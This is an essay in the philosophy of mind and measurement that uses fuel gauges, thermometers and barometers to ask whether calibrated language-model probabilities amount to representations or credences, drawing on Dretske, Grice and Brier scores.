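# Indication and representation in measuring instruments and language models

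## Information, function and calibration

Fuel gauges, nerve cells and language models all have states that vary with conditions elsewhere. The needle of a fuel gauge moves with the level in the tank. The probabilities that a language model computes vary with the text it receives and, indirectly, with the world that people wrote about in its training text. Since the 1970s philosophers of mind have tried to say what more such a state needs to count as a representation, a state with a content that can be correct or incorrect. The question has come up again for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because researchers often describe the probabilities they get from these models as degrees of confidence.

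Suppose someone wires a barometer to a display that turns each pressure reading into a chance of rain, using a table of past weather. If the table is good, rain falls on about 70% of the days when the display shows 70%, and on about 20% of the days when it shows 20%. The display is well calibrated, but nobody would say that it believes anything about the weather. Engineers also try to get calibrated probabilities out of language models, and Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that the scientists who measure these probabilities generally do mean to ascribe degrees of belief to the models. Calibration alone cannot justify that ascription, since the barometer display is calibrated too. What calibration shows about a language model depends on what the model's states carry information about, and on whether any of those states has the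 function of getting something right.

### Natural and non-natural meaning

The usual starting point is the distinction between natural and non-natural meaning in Grice's *Meaning* (1957). "Those spots mean measles" is an example of natural meaning. Nobody can assert it and then add that the patient has no measles. If he has none, the spots meant something else, or nothing. Grice's example of non-natural meaning is three rings of the bell on a bus, which mean that the bus is full. The conductor may ring three times by mistake when there are empty seats, and the rings still mean that the bus is full. Smoke means fire in the natural way, so smoke from a stage machine does not mean fire, even if people believe there is one.

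Grice gave further tests for distinguishing the two kinds of meaning. We can infer from the bell that the conductor meant something by ringing it, and we can put what the rings mean in quotation marks ("the bus is full"). We can't do either with the spots. The sentence about the spots can be reworded as a sentence about a fact without changing its meaning: "The fact that the patient had those spots meant that he had measles." Rewording the sentence about the bell in this way changes its meaning.

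Grice explains non-natural meaning in terms of intentions. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce a belief in her audience, and intends the audience's recognition of this intention to help produce that belief. This may be a good account of what the conductor means, but it cannot explain how the conductor's thoughts come to be about the bus, because intending and recognising are already states with content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out. Thoughts can also be false. Anyone who hopes to explain them in physical terms therefore has to start with a relation like the one between smoke and fire, which leaves no room for falsehood, and show how falsehood becomes possible.

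### What it takes to carry information

Fred Dretske made the best-known attempt in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. He replaced natural meaning with a notion of information that he defined through probability, and Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restated the definition for a wider audience. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

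P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal must make the condition certain, and k alone must not have done so already. Dretske illustrated the role of k with chess. Suppose a player knows that her opponent's own pieces occupy all but two of the squares his knight could have reached. If she learns that the knight is not on one of those two, she also gets the information that it is on the other. A player without that knowledge gets less information from the same signal.

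The connection has to be lawful as well. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in, because it would have read differently if that room had been warmer or colder. It carries no information about the room next door, even if that room also happens to be at 72°F.

Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with a probability of 0.91, without carrying the information that s is both. (If the two are independent, the joint probability is only about 0.83.) Second, each signal in a chain could meet the threshold relative to the one before it, while the last fell below the threshold relative to the first. This would violate what Dretske called the xerox principle, that a copy of a copy should lose no information. Third, someone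 who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and no probability below 1 seems to mark the point where knowledge begins.

One objection is that real signals never make anything certain, since a voltmeter's spring, for example, could weaken or break. Dretske answered that when we talk of information, we always take some conditions as fixed, such as the soundness of the spring, and set the probability of their failing at zero. He admitted that what we may hold fixed is partly a pragmatic matter. This is a drawback, because whether a given meter carries any information may then depend on which breakdowns we have agreed to ignore.

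Other philosophers have dropped the requirement of certainty. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, holds that alarm calls and facial expressions carry information about a state of affairs by changing its probability, relative to background data. On this weaker, statistical view, a bird's call that raises the chance of a nearby hawk from 1% to 40% carries information about hawks, though in Dretske's strict sense it does not carry the information that there is a hawk. A reply to Dretske, *Probability and information*, accepts the result about "both F and G", because people do grow more doubtful of a conclusion as it rests on more pieces of uncertain evidence. *Natural probabilistic information* describes a variant in which the call carries the information that a hawk is 40% likely to be near. For language models, the statistical sense will matter most, since text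 is too unreliable to make much about the world certain.

Mutual information measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other on average. It comes from the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948, and for quantities X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over every pair of values. The result is in bits, and it is zero when the two are independent. Take a place where it rains on half of all days, and a warning light that is on for nine rainy days in ten and for one dry day in ten. Learning the weather outright would be worth 1 bit, and the light supplies about 0.53 of it. The figure gives an amount and leaves out the subject matter. As Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information without truth*, put it, Shannon was interested in how probable it is that a signal gets selected, and not in what the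 signal means. Dretske made a similar complaint: one can average how much information a set of messages carries, but there is no average of the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married.

### The problem of error

If we rewire the light so that it is on for nine *dry* days in ten and one rainy day in ten, the mutual information is still 0.53 bits. Calling the rewired light nearly always wrong assumes that a lit bulb stands for rain, and the formula contains no such assumption.

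Dretske's strict sense of information does not explain error either. When the original light comes on during a dry day, it does not carry the information that it is raining, because it is not raining. But a stone in the garden also fails to carry that information, and the stone is not in error. In the statistical sense, a lit bulb means a 90% chance of rain on any day, and the dry day is one of the 10% of cases that the figure allows for. This pairing of light and weather is less frequent, but that does not make it incorrect.

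The same difficulty arises for the idea that a state is about whatever causes it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the example of a state in a frog's nervous system that is caused by flies and occasionally by a bee. If causes fix the content, the state is about flies-or-bees, so it is correct even when a bee causes it, whereas it would be mistaken if it were about flies alone. Any other apparent source of error can be included in the content in the same way, so the state is never mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces its best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor.

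Taking a state's content to be its most frequent cause does not solve the problem. In the alarm call example, six calls in ten come when there is no hawk. If most of those are responses to falling leaves, the rule implies that the call means leaves and that calls given to hawks are mistakes. Appealing to normal conditions works somewhat better. A person does not confuse a fox with a dog in good light and at close range, so perhaps only what causes a state in such conditions counts towards its content. But even in these conditions, the image of the dog on the retina also causes the state every time, and the proposal gives no reason why the state should have the distal content (the dog) rather than the proximal one (the image). Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call the demand that a theory of content solve both difficulties together "the hard problem", and they press it against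 theories that use only probabilities.

The most common remedy is to bring in function. Not pumping is a failure only for something whose function is to pump, such as a heart. Likewise, a state with the function of indicating a particular thing fails when it occurs without that thing. Dretske's example was a map. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place because makers and users of maps have given blue ink the role of carrying that information. If a careless mapmaker prints blue over dry land, the patch carries no information about water, but it still belongs to a type of mark with that role, so it misrepresents the land. On this account, a representation is an indicator with a function to indicate, and it misrepresents when it does not fulfil that function. The function may be assigned, as when makers give a fuel gauge its job, or selected, as when evolution, learning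 or training keeps a state because of what it indicates.

An assigned function gets its content from people who already have thoughts about water or fuel, so it cannot explain how thought began. Selected functions are the leading candidate for explaining that, but philosophers dispute whether they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have not generally agreed on how to separate the causes that fix content from those that do not, and that the proposals repeatedly risk assuming the notions they are meant to explain. *Situated Neural Representations* likewise finds no consensus on how a theory that starts from causes can account for misrepresentation.

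### Belief, credence and calibration

A state can represent something without being a belief. The blue patch on the map is one example, and *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives a mental one. A person who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant represents herself as a chef. She isn't one, but there is nothing wrong with her imagining it. If she believed it, the belief would be defective simply because it was false, even if it made her more confident in the kitchen. Truth is the standard for belief, while other representational states have other standards. The paper also distinguishes belief from merely carrying information. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow has no beliefs about them.

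A credence is a subject's degree of belief in a proposition. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France believes it very strongly. She need not have any belief about probabilities, and Hofweber and colleagues note that thinking the *chance* of Paris being in France is 99% would be a different belief. Economists often treat credences as a bookkeeping device derived from a person's choices. Keeling and Street argue that people who ascribe credences to language models mean something stronger: real mental states that combine with desires to cause behaviour. A credence of 0.7 in rain, along with a dislike of getting wet, helps explain why somebody takes an umbrella, but the 70% on the barometer's display does not explain the barometer's behaviour in this way.

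Calibration is a match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and a 20% chance on another 50. She is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 70 of the first group and 10 of the second. A single forecast can't be calibrated or uncalibrated, because calibration compares a series of forecasts with what happened. It also doesn't require much skill. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is calibrated, but her forecasts carry no information about which days will be wet.

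A model can meet the definition of calibration wherever its numbers come from. Keeling and Street therefore distinguish measuring a model's credences from eliciting calibrated probabilities, which an engineer might do even if the model has no credences. They cite a warning by the researcher Stephanie Lin and her colleagues that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. Such imitation would be enough for someone who only wants to know which answers to double-check, but researchers who want a model to be honest about its own state of confidence need it to have such a state.

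### Token probabilities, base models and post-trained models

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers for a token in the light of the tokens around it. At the end the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

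pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T),

where xₖ is the logit of token k and T is a setting called temperature. With three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0, and a temperature of 1, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the user halves the temperature, the first rises to about 0.87, although nothing in the model has changed. These are the token probabilities, the model's estimates of which token comes next. To write text, a program draws a token in a lottery weighted by them, adds it to the input and runs the model again. After the question "Who directed Fight Club?", in an example from Keeling and Street, the first draw might produce "David" and the second "Fincher". Each probability attaches to a token as the continuation of a text. A credence would attach to a proposition, such as that Fincher directed the film, and Hofweber and colleagues stress that getting from one to the other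 takes an extra step.

The first stage of training, pretraining, uses text and code, often trillions of words. The model predicts each token from those before it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a penalty for giving the actual next token too low a probability. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but, as Millière and Buckner observe, does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers turn it into a post-trained model by training it further, typically on sample exchanges to teach it the form of a conversation and then on responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They also train some models to write out intermediate steps before answering. A post-trained model still computes a probability for every token, but the probabilities are no longer simply those it learned in pretraining. Training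 on human ratings shifts them towards whatever earns a higher reward, and raters may reward a response for being concise or elegant as well as for being true.

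## A fuel gauge: error made possible by an assigned job

A fuel gauge is a good first example because we know how it works and who gave it its job. In the older electrical design, a float on the end of a hinged arm rests on the fuel. As the tank empties, the float sinks and the arm slides a contact along a resistor, which changes the current in the wire to the dashboard. There the current runs through a coil, whose magnetic field turns the needle against a spring.

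If all the parts work, someone who knows the design can work back along this chain from the needle. A needle at F carries the information, in Dretske's strict sense, that a certain current is flowing in the wire, that the arm is up, and that the tank is full. A full tank weighs more than an empty one, so the needle's position also carries information about something outside the chain, the load on the bolts that hold the tank to the car.

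Dretske regarded this as normal. A signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. In general, a signal that carries information about a condition also carries information about whatever follows from that condition by law. He contrasted this with what sentences mean. If Herman says that he won't come to the party, his words mean only that he won't come, though they may also carry the information that he speaks English.

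Information alone, then, does not determine that the needle is about the fuel. Choosing the condition about which the needle carries the *most* information doesn't help. The fuel affects the needle only through the current, and by a theorem called the data processing inequality, mutual information can't increase along such a chain. The needle therefore never carries more information about the fuel than about the current, and it usually carries less, since the float and the resistor can go wrong too.

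### A needle that sticks

Suppose that the needle sometimes sticks at F. A driver looks at the gauge on 1,000 occasions, and the tank is full on 100 of them. The needle sticks on 2% of occasions, whatever the level of the fuel, so we can expect it to be stuck on 2 of the 100 occasions when the tank is full and on 18 of the other 900. The driver then sees F 118 times, and

P(tank full | needle at F) = 100 / 118 ≈ 0.85.

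Dretske's strict definition requires a probability of 1, so F no longer carries the information that the tank is full on any of the 118 occasions, including the 98 when the tank is full and the needle is moving freely. A needle at the halfway mark still carries the information that the tank is half full, because it never sticks there. In the weaker, statistical sense, F still carries information about a full tank, since it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.85. If the driver filled up more often, so that the tank was full on half of all occasions, the probability of a full tank given F would be 500/510, or about 0.98, which is still too low for the strict sense.

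Dretske's own examples suggest that he would not let us save the strict verdict by treating the needle's free movement as one of the conditions that we hold fixed. This would set the probability of sticking at zero, and F would carry the information again whenever the needle was free. But Dretske also discussed Jimmy, who has a twin called Johnny. According to Dretske, someone who watches Jimmy walk in doesn't thereby know that Jimmy is back if the person at the door might have been Johnny, however seldom Johnny returns at that hour. A needle that sticks one time in 50 seems closer to the Johnny case than to that of the malevolent prankster, whom Dretske lets us ignore.

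As with the rain light, neither sense of information gives us a reason to call the needle wrong on the 18 occasions when it is stuck and the tank is not full. To call those readings false, we need a reason beyond the probabilities to say that the needle should match the state of the tank.

### Giving the needle a job

The gauge's designers gave the needle the job of showing how much fuel is in the tank, and drivers rely on it for that. The needle should therefore point to F only when the tank is full, so the 18 readings of F when the tank is not full are false. On the other 2 occasions the tank happens to be full, so the stuck needle's reading is true by luck, although the gauge is not doing its job. A mechanic would have reason to repair the needle on all 20 occasions, but it misrepresents the tank on only 18 of them.

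Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, defines a representational system as one whose function is to indicate how things stand with something else, and he separates its topic from its comment. The gauge's topic is the amount of fuel in a particular tank, and its comment might be that the tank is almost empty. The wiring determines which tank, so moving the gauge to another car gives it a new topic. A gauge on a warehouse shelf has no topic yet, so its needle, resting at E, does not misrepresent anything. Dretske thought there was little to dispute about the gauge's topic and comment, because we can tell from its construction what it indicates. But we can tell equally well from its construction that the needle indicates the electric current, so we need the function in his definition to single out the fuel.

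This is clearest when every part of the gauge is working. Suppose someone fills the tank with water. The float rises, the current takes its full-tank value, and the needle moves to F. The reading is false because the tank holds no fuel, but it would have been true if the needle's job had been to show the height of the liquid. The table lists the verdict on a needle at F for three jobs that people might have given it.

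| Situation | Job: show the current | Job: show the height of the liquid | Job: show the fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sound, tank full of fuel | true | true | true |
| Needle stuck, tank half full of fuel | false | false | false |
| Faulty resistor passes the full-tank current, tank half full of fuel | true | false | false |
| Gauge sound, tank full of water | true | true | false |

In each row, the needle, the wiring and the contents of the tank stay the same across the columns, so the verdict changes only because the job does. The job also gives the needle a distal content, the fuel, rather than a proximal one such as the current, because drivers care about fuel. A mechanic testing the wire may use the same needle to read the current, and for that purpose the reading is correct even when the tank holds water.

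### A gauge without a maker, and a gauge with a new job

If the job makes error possible, then something that works like a gauge but has no job should be unable to misrepresent. For example, a branch might fall into an abandoned cistern and catch on a ledge at one end while the other end floats, moving up and down the wall with the water. The branch is what Feser (2010), in an account of Dretske's views, calls a natural sign, like metal that expands as the temperature rises. If the branch jams near the top and the water then drains away, its position no longer carries information about the water level, but it doesn't misrepresent the level, because the branch never had the job of indicating it.

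Now suppose a farmer finds the branch, paints a scale on the wall and uses the branch to decide when to water his fields. If the branch jams after that, it gives a false reading. The farmer's use of the branch didn't change it physically, so an assigned function doesn't have to come from a maker or leave any trace in the device.

A gauge's job can also change. Suppose a mechanic disconnects the fuel gauge from the tank and connects it to an oil pressure sensor. If he tells the driver, and they both use it for oil pressure from then on, a needle at F is correct when the pressure is high, even if the tank is empty. If he connected the wrong wire by accident and the driver still relies on the gauge for fuel, the needle still has the job of showing fuel, but it does this very badly and is right about the tank only by coincidence.

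In an in-between case, the driver might notice after a month that the needle follows the oil pressure, and gradually start using it to check the oil pressure while still glancing at it for fuel. It's hard to say when the gauge's job changed, and there may be no answer. The account can still be right about gauges, because a gauge's function depends on what people intend, and their intentions can be unsettled. It would be more troubling if the contents of the driver's own thoughts were unsettled in the same way.

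### Symbols, instruments and natural systems

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske divided representational systems into three kinds that differ in how much people contribute: conventional symbols, instruments such as gauges, and natural systems with functions of their own.

People give a conventional symbol both its job and its connection to what it stands for. Blue ink has no connection to water in itself, and a map informs its users only as long as mapmakers do their work faithfully. Two friends might likewise agree that three quick knocks, a pause and three more will announce one of them. Any other pattern would have worked, and if a stranger happens to use this one, the knock misrepresents who is at the door.

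An instrument already has a physical connection to what it indicates, and people only assign its job. Dretske's examples in his 1984 paper include the doorbell and the tachometer, which shows how fast a car's engine is turning. Drivers could not make a fuel gauge carry information about tyre pressure just by agreeing that it does, because someone would first have to connect it to the tyres. So people choose an instrument's job, but it will work only if they choose something it can indicate.

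With natural systems, people provide neither. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, illustrates Dretske's theory with his cat, Zoey. As a kitten, she found food whenever she heard someone pour it into her dish and went there, so she learned to come running at the sound. According to the theory, this learning gave a state in her brain the job of indicating the sound of food. If the sound of marbles sets off the same state, the state misrepresents the marbles, much as the gauge misrepresents a tank of water. *Dretske on naturalizing the mind* gives the general rule that a state supposed to indicate that it's dark has the content "it's dark". A harder question is whether evolution or learning can settle a state's job precisely enough for this, and the cases of magnetic bacteria and a learned warning signal will test whether they can.

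### Derived and original content

Philosophers call content *derived* when a state has it because of someone's thoughts or intentions, and *original* otherwise. The needle's content is derived because the people who gave the needle its job could already think about fuel. Block (1986) makes a similar distinction based on translation. He says that words on a page have inherited meaning because readers have to translate them into their language of thought, the brain's own system of representations, before they can understand them. Some representations in the brain have autonomous meaning because they need no translation.

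Original content may have an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories based on function as attempts to show how content derives from natural things that are not mental. If one succeeded, the content would still be original in the relevant sense, because it wouldn't come from anyone's earlier thoughts.

Dretske also argued that even a compass has some original intentionality, the philosophers' term for being about something. *Dretske's Compass*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, sets out the argument. A compass indicates magnetic north. Polar bears live in that direction, but the compass does not indicate their habitat, because their living there is a coincidence. If they all moved south, the needle would still point the same way. The compass therefore indicates something more specific than a place on the map,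 and its users did nothing to make it so.

As Dretske acknowledged in his précis, this kind of specificity separates conditions that go together by coincidence, but not conditions that go together by law. A working fuel gauge can't carry the information that the tank is full without also carrying information about the load on the bolts, whereas a driver can believe that the tank is full and never think about bolts. The gauge's assigned function does distinguish fuel from load, but only because the people who assigned it could think about fuel without thinking about bolts. So the compass argument shows at most that an instrument's *information* is independent of us, while the gauge's capacity for error still depends on its makers and users.

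### Error without belief

A gauge with a stuck needle misrepresents the tank, but we don't think it has a false belief. The capacity for error is therefore not enough for belief, and so not enough for credence either. The needle can stop anywhere between E and F, but at three-quarters it represents the tank as three-quarters full, not as 75% likely to be full. In the 1984 paper, Dretske also requires a cognitive representation to help control behaviour by means of what it represents. When a photograph of a black horse covers a hole in the wall, what it represents plays no part, because a photograph of a white cow would cover the hole equally well. A state in a language model that had the job of indicating something and sometimes failed at it would be a representation, but whether it was a credence would remain an open question.

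Some philosophers accept this account of the gauge and apply it to minds as well. They hold that a state has content only to the extent that an interpreter has good reason to assign it one. While the driver was gradually switching from using the gauge for fuel to using it for oil pressure, there was no hidden fact about what the needle meant, and they think the same is true of a brain state whose history fits two descriptions equally well. They add that natural selection selected our brain states for their usefulness, much as a manufacturer chooses a part, so the content of our mental states is as derived as the gauge's.

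Dretske thought this kind of view gets things backwards. In the précis he complains that cognitive scientists often treat information as something minds assign to meaningless events, when the ability to interpret events is what we want to explain. This objection is strong if someone must actually assign the content, because assigning content already involves having a thought about something. It is weaker if a state's content is whatever the best interpretation *would* assign, whether or not anyone ever makes that interpretation. Defenders of that version still have to say what makes an interpretation the best one, and for people they can't appeal to a job that someone else had in mind, as we did for the gauge. But they don't have to credit the gauge with beliefs, because an interpreter can already predict everything the needle will do from the float, the wire and the spring, and gains nothing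 by adding a belief about fuel.

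## Thermometers and barometers: calibration without belief

An engineer calibrates a thermometer by finding out how its readings relate to temperature. Weather forecasters are calibrated in a different sense, when their percentages match how often it rains. The engineer can check a single reading by putting the thermometer in a bath of known temperature. If the bath is at 37°C and the thermometer reads 39°C, the reading is 2 degrees too high. But a single dry day can't test a 70% forecast of rain in this way.

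Researchers who call a language model calibrated mean it in the forecaster's sense. The engineer's sense is simpler, but it is enough to show how much about an instrument can be right or wrong just because of the numbers painted on it.

### How a thermometer gets its numbers

Mercury expands as it warms, so the height of a mercury column in an unmarked glass tube carries information about temperature, but the tube doesn't give the temperature as a number. Early makers added numbers as they pleased. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the history of thermometers, quotes the astronomer Edmond Halley, who complained in 1693 that each workman kept his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another".

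Makers solved this with fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. They marked 0 where the column stood in melting ice and 100 where it stood in boiling water, and divided the space between into equal parts. If those two heights are h₀ and h₁₀₀, a column of height h gets the number

t = 100 × (h − h₀) / (h₁₀₀ − h₀).

If the marks for 0 and 100 degrees are at 4 cm and 24 cm, for example, a column of 9 cm means 25 degrees. Water in a very clean, smooth vessel can get hotter than its usual boiling point before it boils, and Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that the reference points became fixed only through careful handling of the materials.

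Dividing the space equally assumes that mercury expands by the same amount for each degree. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang compared mercury with alcohol and water in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, and lecture notes from NYU reproduce his figures. All three thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers marked them that way. But when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. When the mercury thermometer reads 25, the water one reads 5.

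To find out which liquid expands evenly, we would have to compare each liquid's expansion with the temperature, which requires a thermometer we already trust. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach held that it makes no sense to ask whether two temperature intervals are equal until people have agreed on a standard liquid.

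Chang thinks that scientists did better than that, by a process he calls epistemic iteration. People began with the feeling of hot and cold. They accepted the first instruments because these mostly agreed with the feeling, and later trusted the instruments over their hands when the two disagreed. Each round started from the standard in use and then corrected it. Experiments also limited the choice of liquid. If two alcohol thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one is wrong, so an experimenter can test how well thermometers of one kind agree with each other without knowing any temperatures. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, says that scientists based the temperature scale on the expansion of air in the mid-nineteenth century because of detailed experiments of this sort. The theory of gases later gave them another reason, since it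 relates the behaviour of an ideal gas linearly to temperature.

### A thermometer that is always 2 degrees high

Suppose a nurse tests a thermometer in baths at 35, 37 and 39°C, and it reads 37, 39 and 41. She labels it "subtract 2". She has now calibrated it, according to the official vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement. The JCGM, the international committee that produces this vocabulary, defines calibration as first relating known values to the instrument's readings, then using that relation to get a result from a reading. If the nurse instead moves the scale until the column stands at 37 in the 37°C bath, she has adjusted the thermometer. In its entry on *adjustment of a measuring system*, the JCGM warns against confusing the two operations and adds that an instrument usually needs recalibrating after an adjustment.

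A thermometer that always reads exactly 2 degrees high may be in error, or may only have the wrong numbers on it, but it has not lost any information. It reads 39 only at 37°C, so a reading of 39 makes that temperature certain, as Dretske's strict sense of indication requires. A thermometer that unpredictably reads 2 degrees high or 2 degrees low is much worse. When it reads 39, the bath may be at 37°C or 41°C, and relabelling the scale would not show which.

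The thermometer is wrong because its scale is marked "°C", and people have assigned numbers on such a scale the function of indicating the temperature in degrees Celsius, just as they assigned a function to the fuel gauge. The constant difference can't be the reason, since a thermometer marked in kelvins always reads 273.15 higher than one marked in degrees Celsius, and nobody thinks it is in error. If hospitals adopted a scale of "Celsius plus two", the nurse's thermometer would be correct as it stands. As things are, it is mislabelled, so anyone who takes its reading of 39 at face value gets a false result, although someone who follows the nurse's sticker gets a true one from the same reading.

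Philosophers of measurement distinguish an instrument's *indication*, such as the height of the column in a thermometer, from the *outcome*, which is a claim about the thing measured, such as that the patient's temperature is 37°C, give or take 0.2. Inferring the outcome from the indication requires assumptions about how the instrument works. Tal (2017) argues in *Calibration* that calibrating an instrument is therefore a kind of modelling, in which we build and test a model of the whole measuring process.

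For example, suppose a thermometer hangs in the sun and reads 2 degrees above the air temperature because the sun has warmed its bulb to that reading. We need to correct for sunlight if we model the thermometer as measuring the air, but not if we model it as measuring its own bulb. Tal's doctoral thesis, *The Epistemology of Measurement*, holds that we can settle claims of error only relative to a choice of modelling assumptions.

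On such accounts, the assumptions still have to fit with background theory and the readings of other instruments, and this requirement can even count against an official standard. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder in France. When metrologists compared the cylinder with its copies, most of the copies seemed to have gained mass. The definition implied that the copies had changed, but it was more plausible that the cylinder had lost mass. Realists about measurement, who think that quantities have true values independently of our methods, can easily say this, but they have more trouble explaining how we could detect a bias that all our instruments shared.

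### Percentages on a barometer

We can mark an instrument with percentages instead of degrees. Suppose someone records a barometer's movements for 100 days. It falls on 40 of them, and 28 of those are rainy. It holds steady on the other 60, and 6 of those are rainy. She marks the falling position "70%" and the steady position "10%". Since 28 is 70% of 40 and 6 is 10% of 60, the barometer is perfectly calibrated.

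A card with "34%" printed on it is perfectly calibrated too, because it rained on 34 of the 100 days. The barometer is more useful, and the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the difference. The score is the average, over all the days, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better.

Of the 40 days when the barometer falls, the 28 rainy days each add (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 to the total squared error and the 12 dry days each add 0.7² = 0.49, for a sum of 8.4. The 60 steady days add 6 × 0.81 + 54 × 0.01 = 5.4. The barometer's Brier score is therefore 13.8 / 100 = 0.138, and the card's is 0.34 × 0.66² + 0.66 × 0.34² ≈ 0.224.

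The difference of 0.086 is the barometer's *resolution*. It measures how far the barometer separates the days into groups that differ in how often it rains:

0.4 × (0.70 − 0.34)² + 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.34)² ≈ 0.086.

The card puts every day into the same group, so its resolution is zero. Reading the barometer reduces our average uncertainty about rain on one of these days from about 0.92 bits to about 0.63 bits. Its mutual information with rain is therefore about 0.29 bits, compared with zero for the card.

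Now let q be the percentage marked beside a reading, written as a fraction, and let p be the frequency of rain on days with that reading. The average penalty on those days is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the mark, so the best mark is q = p, and any other mark raises the total by (q − p)². The average of this increase over all the days is the penalty for poor calibration. The table shows what happens when we change only the barometer's marks.

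| Marks (falling / steady) | Penalty for poor calibration | Resolution | Brier score | Information about rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 10% | 0 | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.29 bits |
| 100% / 0% | 0.042 | 0.086 | 0.180 | 0.29 bits |
| 10% / 70% | 0.360 | 0.086 | 0.498 | 0.29 bits |
| The card: 34% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.224 | none |

Someone who swaps the two marks gets a much worse score than the card, but the information stays the same, as it did when we rewired the rain light. We can fix this by changing the labels, as we can with a thermometer that is always 2 degrees high. But changing the labels can't give the card any resolution or fix a thermometer that is unpredictably high or low.

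### Any indicator can become calibrated

Marking each position of the barometer with the frequency of rain made it calibrated, and the same method works for anything. Let R be the reading of some device, with finitely many possible values, and let Y be 1 if the outcome of interest occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Give each reading r the label

f(r) = P(Y = 1 | R = r).

Now take all the cases with a certain label, q. Several different readings may share that label. Among those cases, the frequency of the outcome is

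P(Y = 1 | f(R) = q) = Σ P(R = r) f(r) / Σ P(R = r),

where both sums run over the readings labelled q. Since f(r) = q for each of these readings, the top is q times the bottom, and the result is q. So the outcome occurs in exactly a fraction q of the cases labelled q, which is what calibration requires.

The proof works even for a device that has no beliefs and carries no information about whether it will rain on a particular day. If we toss a coin every morning, it will rain on about 34% of the days with heads and about 34% of the days with tails. If we label both sides 34%, the coin is as well calibrated as the card.

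Calibration depends on the population of cases being labeled, so it can disappear when we divide that population differently. Suppose that 20 of the 40 days with a falling barometer were in winter, when 18 of them were rainy, and the other 20 were in summer, when 10 were rainy. The "70%" mark is right for the year as a whole, but the frequency was 90% in winter and 50% in summer. Adding separate marks for the two seasons would give a calibrated barometer with better resolution. The single mark was also calibrated, so calibration alone doesn't determine which figure to use when the barometer falls in July.

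Calibration is also guaranteed only for the population that supplied the frequencies. If a barometer were so finely graduated that it gave a different reading on each of the 100 days, every reading would be labelled either 100% or 0%. The barometer would be perfectly calibrated on those days, with a Brier score of 0, but its labels would only record what had happened and might be useless the following year. A serious test of calibration therefore uses cases that played no part in choosing the labels.

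### The barometer in another climate

Suppose the owner takes the barometer, with its "70%" and "10%" marks, to a drier town. Over 100 days there, it again falls on 40 and holds steady on 60, but it rains on only 12 of the falling days and 3 of the steady ones. The frequencies of rain are now 30% and 5%. The barometer's Brier score is 0.178, which is worse than the 0.164 the old "34%" card would get there. The barometer still carries some information about rain, though only about 0.09 bits. If the owner changed the marks to "30%" and "5%", its score would fall to about 0.113.

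In the new town, the barometer still registers air pressure as well as ever. Its "70%" mark is wrong if rain follows a falling barometer more or less often there than the mark indicates, which a single dry day can't establish. Even then, the mark is wrong only if its job is to give the frequency for wherever the barometer happens to be. If the maker engraved "for use in Bergen" on the case, the marks may still be true of Bergen, and the owner is mistaken in applying them to the new town.

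This is a better candidate for error than anything we found in the frequencies, but its content comes from the maker and the owner, as the fuel gauge's did. It makes no difference to the barometer which town the marks are about, and nothing in it detects or responds to the fact that they no longer match the weather.

### From calibration to credence

These cases support a strong objection to inferring credences from calibration. Anyone with an indicator and a record of outcomes can produce calibrated probabilities by relabelling the indicator's readings, and these two things fully explain the calibration. Suppose you think it 20% likely that a certain system has credences, and then learn that engineers have relabelled its outputs to make them calibrated. They would have succeeded whether or not it had credences, so your estimate should stay at 20%. Credences also don't need to be calibrated,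 since an overconfident person still has degrees of belief, even though they are too high.

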